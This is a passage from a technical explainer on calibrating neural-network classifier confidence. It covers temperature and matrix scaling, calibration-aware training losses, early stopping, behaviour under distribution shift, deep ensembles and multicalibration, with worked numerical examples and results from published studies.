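| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

A temperature above 1 reduces confidence and one below 1 increases it, so the method can correct either overconfidence or underconfidence. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so fox stays first at every temperature and accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes an answer. It also shows that the method works without the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same probabilities.

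With more than two classes, though, temperature scaling can change the order of confidences across photographs and therefore alter AUROC. Suppose a ten-class network gives one photograph probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for two classes and almost zero for the rest. It gives another photograph 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other nine. At T = 2, the first photograph's confidence falls only slightly, to 0.51, but the second's falls to 0.27, which reverses their order.

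To choose T, one computes the average log loss on held-out data at different temperatures and picks the temperature with the lowest loss. Suppose 100 held-out photographs all get the logits 4, 2 and 1, and 63 of them show foxes, 23 dogs and 14 cats. The average log loss is 1.05 at T = 1, 0.90 at T = 2 and 0.93 at T = 3, so the best temperature is close to 2, where the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Real photographs get different logits, but the same T is used for all of them.

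The best T is easy to find because log loss is a convex function of 1/T and so has no false minima. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. Minimizing log loss again can correct the overconfidence that training with log loss caused, because T is a single parameter fitted to fresh data and has little room to overfit.

The best temperature is unique if the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. If it makes none, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 1. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this usually happens because the held-out set is too small. They suggest either smoothing the fit slightly or requiring T to be at least 1, though the second option would prevent the method from correcting an underconfident network.

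In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that Guo and colleagues' published code often stopped before reaching the best T. Over 1,365 experiments on tabular data, the code worsened the Brier score by 0.011 on average, while a correct implementation improved it by 0.002. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the fault, but earlier comparisons that relied on the code may have underrated the method.

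T can also be set so that average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data, as in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023). On eight image classifiers, this method and minimizing log loss gave similar temperatures, all above 1. For the VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, minimizing log loss gave T = 2.14 and reduced the ECE from 0.199 to 0.053, while matching confidence to accuracy gave T = 2.28 and an ECE of 0.048.

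A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others. In the example used for Platt scaling, the answers at 0.9 need T = 1.6 and those at 0.6 need T = 0.65. Platt scaling could correct both because it has an extra parameter, b.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift, replacing the logit zᵢ with aᵢzᵢ + bᵢ. It can correct a network that is overconfident about dogs but not about foxes. Matrix scaling replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a square table of weights. Each corrected logit can then depend on all the original ones, so a high logit for wolf could lower the corrected logit for dog.

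With k classes, vector scaling has 2k parameters and matrix scaling has k(k + 1). That is 200 and 10,100 parameters for CIFAR-100, and 2,000 and about a million for ImageNet. Both methods can change the network's answers. If vector scaling adds 3 to the dog logit in the example above, the logits become 4, 5 and 1, and the answer changes from fox to dog.

### Why one parameter often beat many

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives the ECE with 15 bins for five of them.

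| Data and number of classes | Untreated | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 20 News (articles), 20 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| Birds, 200 | 0.092 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 |
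| ImageNet, 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.022 | did not converge |

Temperature scaling was best or tied for best on the three image sets with the most classes. Histogram binning had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and on the news articles, but binned ECE tends to favour methods that also use bins.

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so with unlimited data its log loss could not be higher. But on CIFAR-100 it had twice as many parameters as there were held-out photographs, and it fitted noise in them. Vector scaling had enough data, but its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it amounted to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional". This fits the earlier explanation that the logits all grow together during training.

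### Regularized matrix scaling

Temperature scaling cannot always make the correction a classifier needs. Berta and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which logistic regression separates two classes whose inputs each follow a bell curve. If the two curves have different spreads, the exact correction includes the square of the logit, which neither temperature nor Platt scaling can reproduce. They also argued that the extra parameters of matrix scaling can be useful, and that they had failed because of overfitting.

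Their structured matrix scaling applies temperature scaling first and then fits a matrix of the form

W = I + diag(v) + M.

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The vector v adjusts each class's own multiplier, M holds the effects of classes on one another, and b shifts the logits as before. The fit minimises the log loss plus a penalty on the size of each group of parameters:

log loss + λ_b (k^ρ / n^τ) ‖b‖ + λ_v (k^ρ / n^τ) ‖v‖ + λ_M ((k(k − 1))^ρ / n^τ) ‖M‖

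Here n is the number of held-out cases, and the λs and exponents are settings that Berta and colleagues chose in advance. With 100 classes, 5,000 cases and both exponents set to 1, the factor in front of M is 1.98, about a hundred times the 0.02 in front of v. When data are scarce, the penalties keep b, v and M close to zero, so the method does little more than temperature scaling, while more data allow a more detailed correction.

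In the 1,365 experiments, structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0046 on average, compared with 0.0024 for temperature scaling. Plain matrix scaling raised it by 0.0018. The advantage of structured matrix scaling over temperature scaling depended strongly on the network. For LeNet on CIFAR-100, structured matrix scaling reduced the log loss by 0.273 and temperature scaling reduced it by 0.134. For the 110-layer ResNet, the reductions were 0.608 and 0.602, so temperature scaling achieved nearly the same improvement with a single parameter.

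*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. It ranked methods by their improvement in Brier score and counted how often each beat the others. Structured matrix scaling came first on average for problems with more than two classes. On most of the image sets, it beat about 95% of the other methods, while the untreated probabilities beat fewer than 20%. Plain matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling. The same team developed structured matrix scaling and the benchmark, but published the predictions and code so that others can check the ranking.

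More flexible corrections did not always do best. On ImageNet, matrix scaling would have needed about a million parameters, so Berta and colleagues left it out. The best method there was ensemble temperature scaling, a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and an equal probability for every class. On tabular datasets with only three classes, smooth curves fitted separately to each class beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. On two-class problems, Platt scaling of the logits and two similar methods with three parameters did best overall. But for older types of classifier on two-class tabular datasets, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities.

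Histogram binning and ordinary isotonic regression often made the Brier score worse even when they improved the ECE. This may explain why Hekler and colleagues, who mainly used ECE, ranked a form of isotonic regression above temperature scaling on ImageNet, although their version preserves accuracy. Temperature scaling is still a sensible first choice for a network with many classes. With a few dozen classes and enough held-out data, rescaling with a regularized matrix is worth trying. Changing the training loss is an alternative to both.

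### Inputs that receive the same outputs

All these methods use only the network's outputs, so two inputs with the same outputs get the same corrected probabilities, however different the inputs are. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 0.6 risk of cancer to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated for this group, but the group could contain one subgroup in which every patient has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

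If the two subgroups are equally large, the Brier score for these patients is 0.24. A forecaster who knew each patient's subgroup would score 0.08. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the 0.16 difference the grouping loss, and no post-hoc method that uses only the outputs can reduce it. Temperature scaling preserves all the information in the outputs, because different outputs stay different. Binning merges some outputs, which can increase the grouping loss.

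Nobody can measure the full grouping loss on real data, because the data contain only outcomes, not the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound by dividing cases with similar confidence into groups with similar features and comparing how often the event happened in each group. They found grouping loss in trained image and language networks.

The errors can also cancel, so that a reliability diagram looks almost perfect. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) built artificial data with three clusters of inputs and shifted the clusters' true logits by −1, 0 and 1. At confidence 0.5, the true probabilities in the three clusters are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, which average 0.50. Temperature scaling has nothing to correct, although two of the three clusters are badly miscalibrated.

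Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a second network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, without giving it each input's cluster. They then estimated the error for each input by averaging the difference between outcome and confidence over its neighbours, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. When they applied the method to twelve language models on four benchmarks, they often found that a model was overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others, though some models erred in much the same way throughout. Correcting each region separately helped most when the errors varied strongly across inputs. In those cases, it reduced calibration error in regions where temperature scaling and isotonic regression reduced it less. This correction requires the question as well as the confidence, and enough marked answers to each kind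 of question to estimate the local error.

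## Can a classifier be trained to be calibrated?

Ordinary training pushes a network towards calibration because log loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a network gives many answers a confidence of 0.7 and only 60% of them are right. If we score each answer as right or wrong, the average log loss is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.673 without changing any answers, so a network that stays at 0.7 has not minimised its loss.

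A loss is strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to minimize its expected value. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under any such loss, a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated exactly when replacing each probability it outputs with another, according to a fixed rule, cannot lower the expected loss. This is because, among all cases given the same probability, the expected loss is lowest when that probability equals the rate at which the event happens.

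This condition is much easier to meet than finding the best possible model. The base-rate forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day meets it, since no other single number would do better. Real networks meet it only approximately, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with error bounds, which considers only smooth relabellings. If the best smooth relabelling would lower the Brier score by g, then the smooth calibration error, a relative of the ECE that needs no bins, is at most √g. For example, if g is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to many classes, which is necessary for applying it to text.

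The model must also be able to compute the relabelling. Suppose the inputs of class A are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of class B between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 both classes are equally likely, and outside that range the class is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a single S-shaped curve, and the best one gives class B a probability of about 0.79 at an input of 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5, and about 0.83 at 1.1, where the true probability is 1. A deep network can compute a smooth relabelling with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect that a well-trained one has already made any easy improvement of this kind. They offer this as a heuristic, since nobody has proved that training finds every such improvement.

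### When a network fits its training set too closely

The theorem concerns the loss on new cases, but training minimises the loss on the training set. If a network has memorised its training photographs, no relabelling can improve its training loss, even if lower confidence would greatly reduce its loss on new photographs.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) studied the late rise in test log loss that Guo and colleagues had seen. In a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the rise began after 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and came entirely from misclassified photographs. Błasiok and colleagues think the gap between training loss and test loss explains why older image classifiers were worse calibrated than many newer models. The older ones fitted small datasets almost perfectly, whereas the newer ones train on so much data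 that their training and test losses are nearly the same.

Developers who have only a small dataset can change the loss or the data so that extreme confidence no longer pays.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing moves these targets closer together. With K classes and a strength of ε, the target for class i is

tᵢ = (1 − ε)yᵢ + ε/K,

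where yᵢ is the original 1 or 0. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Raising the right class above 0.91 now increases the loss, so the logits stop growing.

Label smoothing introduces a bias, even with unlimited data. Suppose 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show foxes. The average target for fox is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.64, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.64 instead of the true 0.70. Smoothing pulls every probability towards 1/K. It improves calibration only to the extent that this underconfidence cancels the overconfidence from overfitting.

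Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), found that label smoothing lowered the ECE of a 32-layer ResNet from 0.195 to 0.023 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.064 to 0.027 on CIFAR-10. These are best cases, because they chose the smoothing strength ε by the ECE on the test data. The best ε fell as the training set grew, as one would expect if two opposite errors have to cancel.

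### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. If p is the probability given to the right class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p.

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary log loss. Larger values weaken the gradient, the signal that changes the weights, once p is high. Mukhoti and colleagues derive a formula for the gradient at the last layer. At γ = 3, this gradient is 29% larger than under log loss when p = 0.1, but only 0.4% as large when p = 0.9. Training therefore does little to enlarge the logits for photographs the network already gets right. They also show that minimising focal loss favours probabilities that are more spread out.

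Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule, and it can bias probabilities more than label smoothing does. With two classes, γ = 3 and a true probability of 0.70, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts about 0.56. This bias remains when inputs that look the same have different labels, even though, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, the loss for a single labelled example is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1.

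On CIFAR-100, focal loss with γ = 3 lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 0.175 to 0.051. Using γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest lowered it to 0.045. But on film-review sentences, γ = 3 raised the ECE of a language classifier from 0.074 to 0.161. The best temperature for that classifier was 0.5, so focal loss had made it severely underconfident. *AdaFocal* (2022) addresses this by adjusting γ during training based on whether the network is over- or underconfident on held-out data.

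### Mixup

Mixup changes the data instead of the loss. It blends pairs of training examples and their labels in the same proportion:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

If λ is 0.7, a photograph of a fox blended with one of a dog gets a target of 0.7 for fox and 0.3 for dog. Training draws a new λ at random for each pair, so the network learns from many examples for which full confidence would be wrong. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports better calibration on both images and text.

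However, test photographs are not blends, and nothing in mixup ties the lower confidence to the error rate on real photographs. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) similarly criticizes both mixup and label smoothing because neither uses a measure of calibration during training and both may reduce discrimination.

### Penalties on calibration error

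A more direct approach is to add a measure of miscalibration to the log loss. The ordinary ECE is unsuitable because it jumps when a prediction crosses a bin edge, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Soft ECE, which Karandikar and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides each prediction among all the bins. A prediction with confidence c gives bin b the share

exp(−(c − m_b)²/τ) / Σ exp(−(c − m_j)²/τ),

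where m_b is the centre of the bin, τ controls how widely the prediction is spread, and the sum runs over all bins j. The usual ECE formula then uses these shares in place of counts.

The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced in 2018, compares predictions in pairs:

MMCE² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − cᵢ)(rⱼ − cⱼ) k(cᵢ, cⱼ).

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The kernel k is close to 1 when two confidences are similar and shrinks as they move apart. Two wrong answers at 0.9 confidence contribute a product of 0.81, while a right and a wrong one contribute −0.09. If nine out of ten answers at 0.9 confidence are right, the products add up to zero.

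Mukhoti and colleagues found that adding MMCE to the log loss lowered the 50-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 0.175 to 0.153 and did not help a 110-layer ResNet. A likely reason is that the penalty measures calibration error on the training photographs, and a network that has memorised them has almost no calibration error on them.

### Do the gains survive temperature scaling?

Temperature scaling takes so little compute that a training-time method is worth using mainly if it still beats plain training after both networks have been temperature-scaled. The table gives the ECE on CIFAR-100 before and after temperature scaling, for a 50-layer ResNet in the first study and a 32-layer one in the second.

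| Training loss | Mukhoti and colleagues: before | After | Wang and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.175 | 0.034 | 0.195 | 0.014 |
| Label smoothing | 0.078 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Focal loss | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 0.036 | – | – |
| Log loss with MMCE | 0.153 | 0.024 | – | – |

In both studies, label smoothing loses its advantage over log loss after scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and dataset. Label smoothing had a lower ECE than log loss in ten of them before scaling, but a higher ECE in all eleven afterward. Wang and colleagues also found that label smoothing had a higher ECE after scaling on all four datasets they tested, though the difference on CIFAR-100 was negligible.

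The two studies disagree about focal loss. After scaling, focal loss with two values of γ beat log loss in all eleven of Mukhoti and colleagues' combinations, but log loss beat focal loss on all four of Wang and colleagues' datasets. Wang and colleagues' comparison is somewhat unfair to focal loss, because they chose the γ that gave the lowest ECE before scaling, which need not be the best value afterwards. Their choice of γ = 5 also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.6% to 60.4%.

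Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, tuned each method by its log loss on held-out data, then compared log loss on test data after temperature scaling. Label smoothing was worse than plain training in all five image experiments. Focal loss was better in the four CIFAR experiments, though often only slightly, but worse on Tiny-ImageNet and all three tabular datasets. On news articles, both methods beat plain training, and label smoothing reduced the log loss from 0.73 to 0.64. Scaling also made the methods' ECEs much more similar. On the CIFAR datasets, they ranged from 0.022 to 0.063 before scaling and from 0.005 to 0.011 after.

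On ImageNet, the effect of training for calibration varies with the network. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) tested MDCA, a training loss that penalises the gap between each class's average probability and its frequency. MDCA barely changed the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet but raised a Vision Transformer's from 0.056 to 0.108. A post-hoc method that adapts the temperature to each image's margin reduced both networks' ECE to about 0.005.

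### Why lower confidence can cost discrimination

Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it cannot restore distinctions that training has removed. To check whether training had removed any, Wang and colleagues recorded the epoch from which the network always classified each training photograph correctly. Photographs learned later are presumably harder. With log loss, the photographs' largest logits varied widely and partly reflected this difficulty, whereas label smoothing squeezed them into a narrow range in which easy and hard photographs had similar values.

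Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) observed in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing packs the examples of each class into tight clusters. This removes information about which other classes a photograph resembles, although they found no harm to calibration. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates, including popular calibration methods, make misclassified cases harder to detect.

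If so, a loss that increases overconfidence might even help when followed by temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues tried an inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ ln p, which gives more weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Before scaling, it usually produced a higher ECE than log loss. After scaling, it produced a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on a set of house-number photographs. On news articles, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best, so the best loss depended on the dataset.

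A training-time method can still help after temperature scaling if it improves the predictions themselves. Horowitz and Gal's method links each training example to the ten others that the network represents most similarly, and penalises differences between their predicted probabilities. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest log loss in seven of eight image and tabular experiments. For the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, its log loss was 0.79, against 0.85 for plain training. Random links worked less well in all three experiments that included them, so the benefit does not come from smoothing alone. Part of the improvement in log loss comes from higher accuracy.

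### Refine, then calibrate

Developers often stop training at the epoch with the lowest log loss on held-out data. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong criterion if developers will recalibrate the network afterwards. Recalibration can remove the calibration error from the loss, but not the remainder, called refinement error, which falls as discrimination improves. The two parts usually reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total is a compromise between them.

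Berta and colleagues fit a temperature on the held-out data after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest loss after scaling. In an invented example, the held-out loss is 0.60 at epoch 80 and 0.70 at epoch 200, and temperature scaling reduces these to 0.58 and 0.52. The usual rule compares the losses before scaling and keeps epoch 80, whereas their method keeps epoch 200, because that epoch's higher loss came mostly from overconfidence that the temperature corrects.

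They trained two kinds of image classifier ten times on each of three datasets. Their rule generally gave a lower test log loss than the usual rule followed by temperature scaling, and it was more consistent than stopping at the highest accuracy. It also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller datasets were noisy. Developers who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch can use the Brier score to decide when to stop, since it is less sensitive than log loss to sudden changes in calibration.

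Stopping training when calibration is best would be a mistake, because it can reduce accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues stopped training a network with log loss at its lowest held-out ECE, its test ECE improved but it made many more errors. Recalibration may be unnecessary for an ensemble, which averages several networks' probabilities. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found no significant further benefit from temperature scaling when the stopping point was chosen for the ensemble as a whole.

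Two papers combine the stages differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) first trains most of the network to separate the classes, then freezes that part and trains a final layer with calibration penalties. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train all the layers together on the same data with ordinary log loss, but update the final layer more slowly than the rest. They treat that layer as the calibrator, so the method needs no extra parameters or separate calibration set, though developers still have to choose the slower learning rate.

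For a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this reduced the test log loss from 2.98 to 1.08, compared with 1.78 for temperature scaling. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.5%, so better calibration cannot explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, the method only matched temperature scaling's log loss of 0.38 and was slightly less accurate. With a Vision Transformer on the same dataset, its log loss again matched that of temperature scaling, at 0.76, while post-hoc matrix scaling reached 0.74.

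## Does calibration hold when the data change?

Researchers usually fit a correction on one random part of a dataset and test it on another. After release, a network often receives data unlike either part, such as X-rays from a new scanner or photographs taken in fog. Researchers call this distribution shift.

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a fox or a dog. After temperature scaling, its confidence is 0.9 on every clear photograph and 90% of its answers are right, so its calibration error is zero. In fog its confidence stays at 0.9, but only 60% of its answers are right, so the error rises to 0.3. A further temperature of 5.4 would lower the confidence to 0.6. If its confidence is also 0.9 at dusk but 75% of its answers are right, the best further temperature is 2.0. Neither temperature can be determined from the clear photographs used for the original fit.

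A network can stay confident on inputs unlike its training data because training constrains its outputs only where there are training data. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch a two-class network that gives a probability of 1 to an input far from its training examples because of how its logit extrapolates.

### Temperature scaling on corrupted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how much calibration worsens when the data change. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and fitted temperatures on clean held-out photographs. They then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also trained a network to predict ad clicks and replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values.

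The table gives the median ECE over the distorted versions of each dataset, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks. Monte Carlo dropout averages many runs of one network with randomly chosen units switched off.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
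| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions, but its ECE rose sharply as they became stronger. It still performed better than no correction on photographs, but worse than no correction on the click data. The ensemble performed best on strongly distorted photographs. On the click data, its ECE was no better than the uncorrected network's, but its median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385).

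Inputs from classes absent from training were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Newer networks and real shifts

Later image classifiers do not all follow this pattern. Calibration declined more slowly in the Vision Transformers that Minderer and colleagues tested. Hekler and colleagues found that calibration improved for the newer networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. The ECE of these networks was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while that of older networks was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

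The newer networks were initially underconfident, and the shift lowered their accuracy more than their confidence, so the two errors partly cancelled. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence and so prevents this cancellation. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 78%, and a shift lowers both figures to 70%. The network is now calibrated on average. If a developer had first used temperature scaling to raise its confidence to 86%, it would probably be overconfident after the shift. This happened to EVA at the two highest distortion intensities, where its ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no correction.

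Temperature scaling can also make almost no difference. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images changed one classifier's ECE on cloudy images from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that can become less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

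In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real shifts, including new scanners, patient populations and tissue-staining procedures. Networks that started from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. For single networks, the most effective correction was to add texture photographs unrelated to the task to the calibration set. With about one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts.

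However, the textures often made calibration worse on ordinary test images. Training methods showed the same trade-off. Without any post-hoc correction, label smoothing combined with a reward for spread-out probabilities gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but it often worsened calibration on ordinary images. One would expect this if these methods mostly lower confidence everywhere, which improves calibration when accuracy falls but worsens it on ordinary images.

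### Averaging over networks

Ensembles lower confidence more selectively, on inputs where their members disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training five copies of a network with a proper scoring rule. Every copy learns from the full training set, but from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. For a new input, one runs all M copies and averages the probabilities they give each class:

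p(class) = (p₁(class) + … + p_M(class)) / M

Wu and Gales (2021) point out in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average. Suppose one network gives fox 0.9 and dog 0.1, while another gives fox 0.3 and dog 0.7. The ensemble answers fox with confidence 0.6, although its members' confidences in their own answers, 0.9 and 0.7, average 0.8. If both members had answered fox, the ensemble's confidence would have equalled their average.

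Bayesian methods justify such averaging by the fact that many settings of the weights fit the training data. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that it gives to the training labels. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, π. The prediction is the average over all weights w, weighted by the posterior:

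p(class | x) = ∫ p_w(class | x) π(w | training data) dw

This integral is far too large to compute for a modern network. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) describes a deep ensemble as a crude approximation to it that uses a few trained networks in place of all the plausible ones. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and draws new weights each time the network runs. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits but was difficult to train on larger problems.

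Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, and developers normally leave every unit on afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani also switch off random units during prediction, run the network many times on the same input and average the outputs. They prove that this approximates Bayesian inference in a related probabilistic model.

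All these methods require more computing resources than temperature scaling. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as a single network. Dropout requires storing only one network, but Ovadia and colleagues ran it 128 times per photograph. They found that most of the benefit came from the first five networks or runs.

A larger single network may do as well as an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) measures uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty is then the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions. In the fox example, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48. The ensemble's Brier score, summed over the classes, is also lower than its members' average by exactly this variance.

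An ensemble's members disagreed more on shifted photographs than on ordinary ones. But Abe and colleagues found that the disagreement was nearly the same when they compared photographs on which the individual members were equally uncertain. Ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks that performed equally well on ordinary data. Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's width did not help under stronger shifts, so a wider network is not automatically a substitute for an ensemble. Disagreement is harder to interpret in language models because a question may have several acceptable answers.

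### Why an average of calibrated forecasts can be underconfident

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two calibrated doctors who each give a patient a 0.9 chance of being healthy, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. A doctor who had seen both results would be more confident than 0.9, the average of the two forecasts.

Suppose half of all patients are healthy and each test is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The tests agree for 82% of patients. The averaged forecast then has a confidence of 0.9 but is right 98.8% of the time, whether the tests indicate health or illness. The tests disagree for the remaining 18%, where the average of 0.5 is correct.

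Rahaman and Thiery derive a general formula for yes-or-no questions. A calibrated forecaster who gives probabilities p has an expected Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p). If p is instead the average of two calibrated forecasts, p₁ and p₂, then

average of p(1 − p) − Brier score = ½ × average of (p₁ − p₂)².

In the doctors' case, this is 0.119 − 0.061 = 0.058. The left side is zero for any calibrated forecast, so the average of two calibrated forecasts can be calibrated only if the two forecasts always agree.

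An ensemble of calibrated neural networks can be underconfident, even though its members usually share their training data. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. Averaging their predictions cannot raise this confidence, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident. Averaging improves calibration when the members are overconfident enough to offset this effect. Networks trained with mixup on CIFAR-100 were already underconfident, and Monte Carlo dropout raised their ECE from 0.049 to 0.091.

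Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the average. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this order was usually better on ordinary data, but calibrating the members before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift. Averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble underconfident, which probably helps offset the overconfidence that shift causes, as underconfidence did for Hekler and colleagues' newer networks.

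### Opposite errors in different groups

A score can also lose its calibration when only the mix of cases changes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to choose patients for follow-up visits. Suppose half the patients with a score of 0.3 are older, and 40% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones become seriously ill. The errors for the two groups cancel, and 30% become ill overall, which matches the score. At another hospital with the same rates in each group, but where 90% of the patients with this score are older, 38% become ill.

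Correcting the score separately for older and younger patients would solve this problem, but groups often overlap. If a score of 0.3 should be raised to 0.4 for older patients and lowered to 0.25 for diabetic patients, it is unclear what score an older diabetic patient should get. Correcting the scores for one group can also make them worse for the other.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a single score to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap:

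P(event | score = v, patient in G) = v, for every group G on the list and every score v.

The multicalibration error that Dai and colleagues estimated in their artificial worlds is the largest value, over all groups and score bins, of

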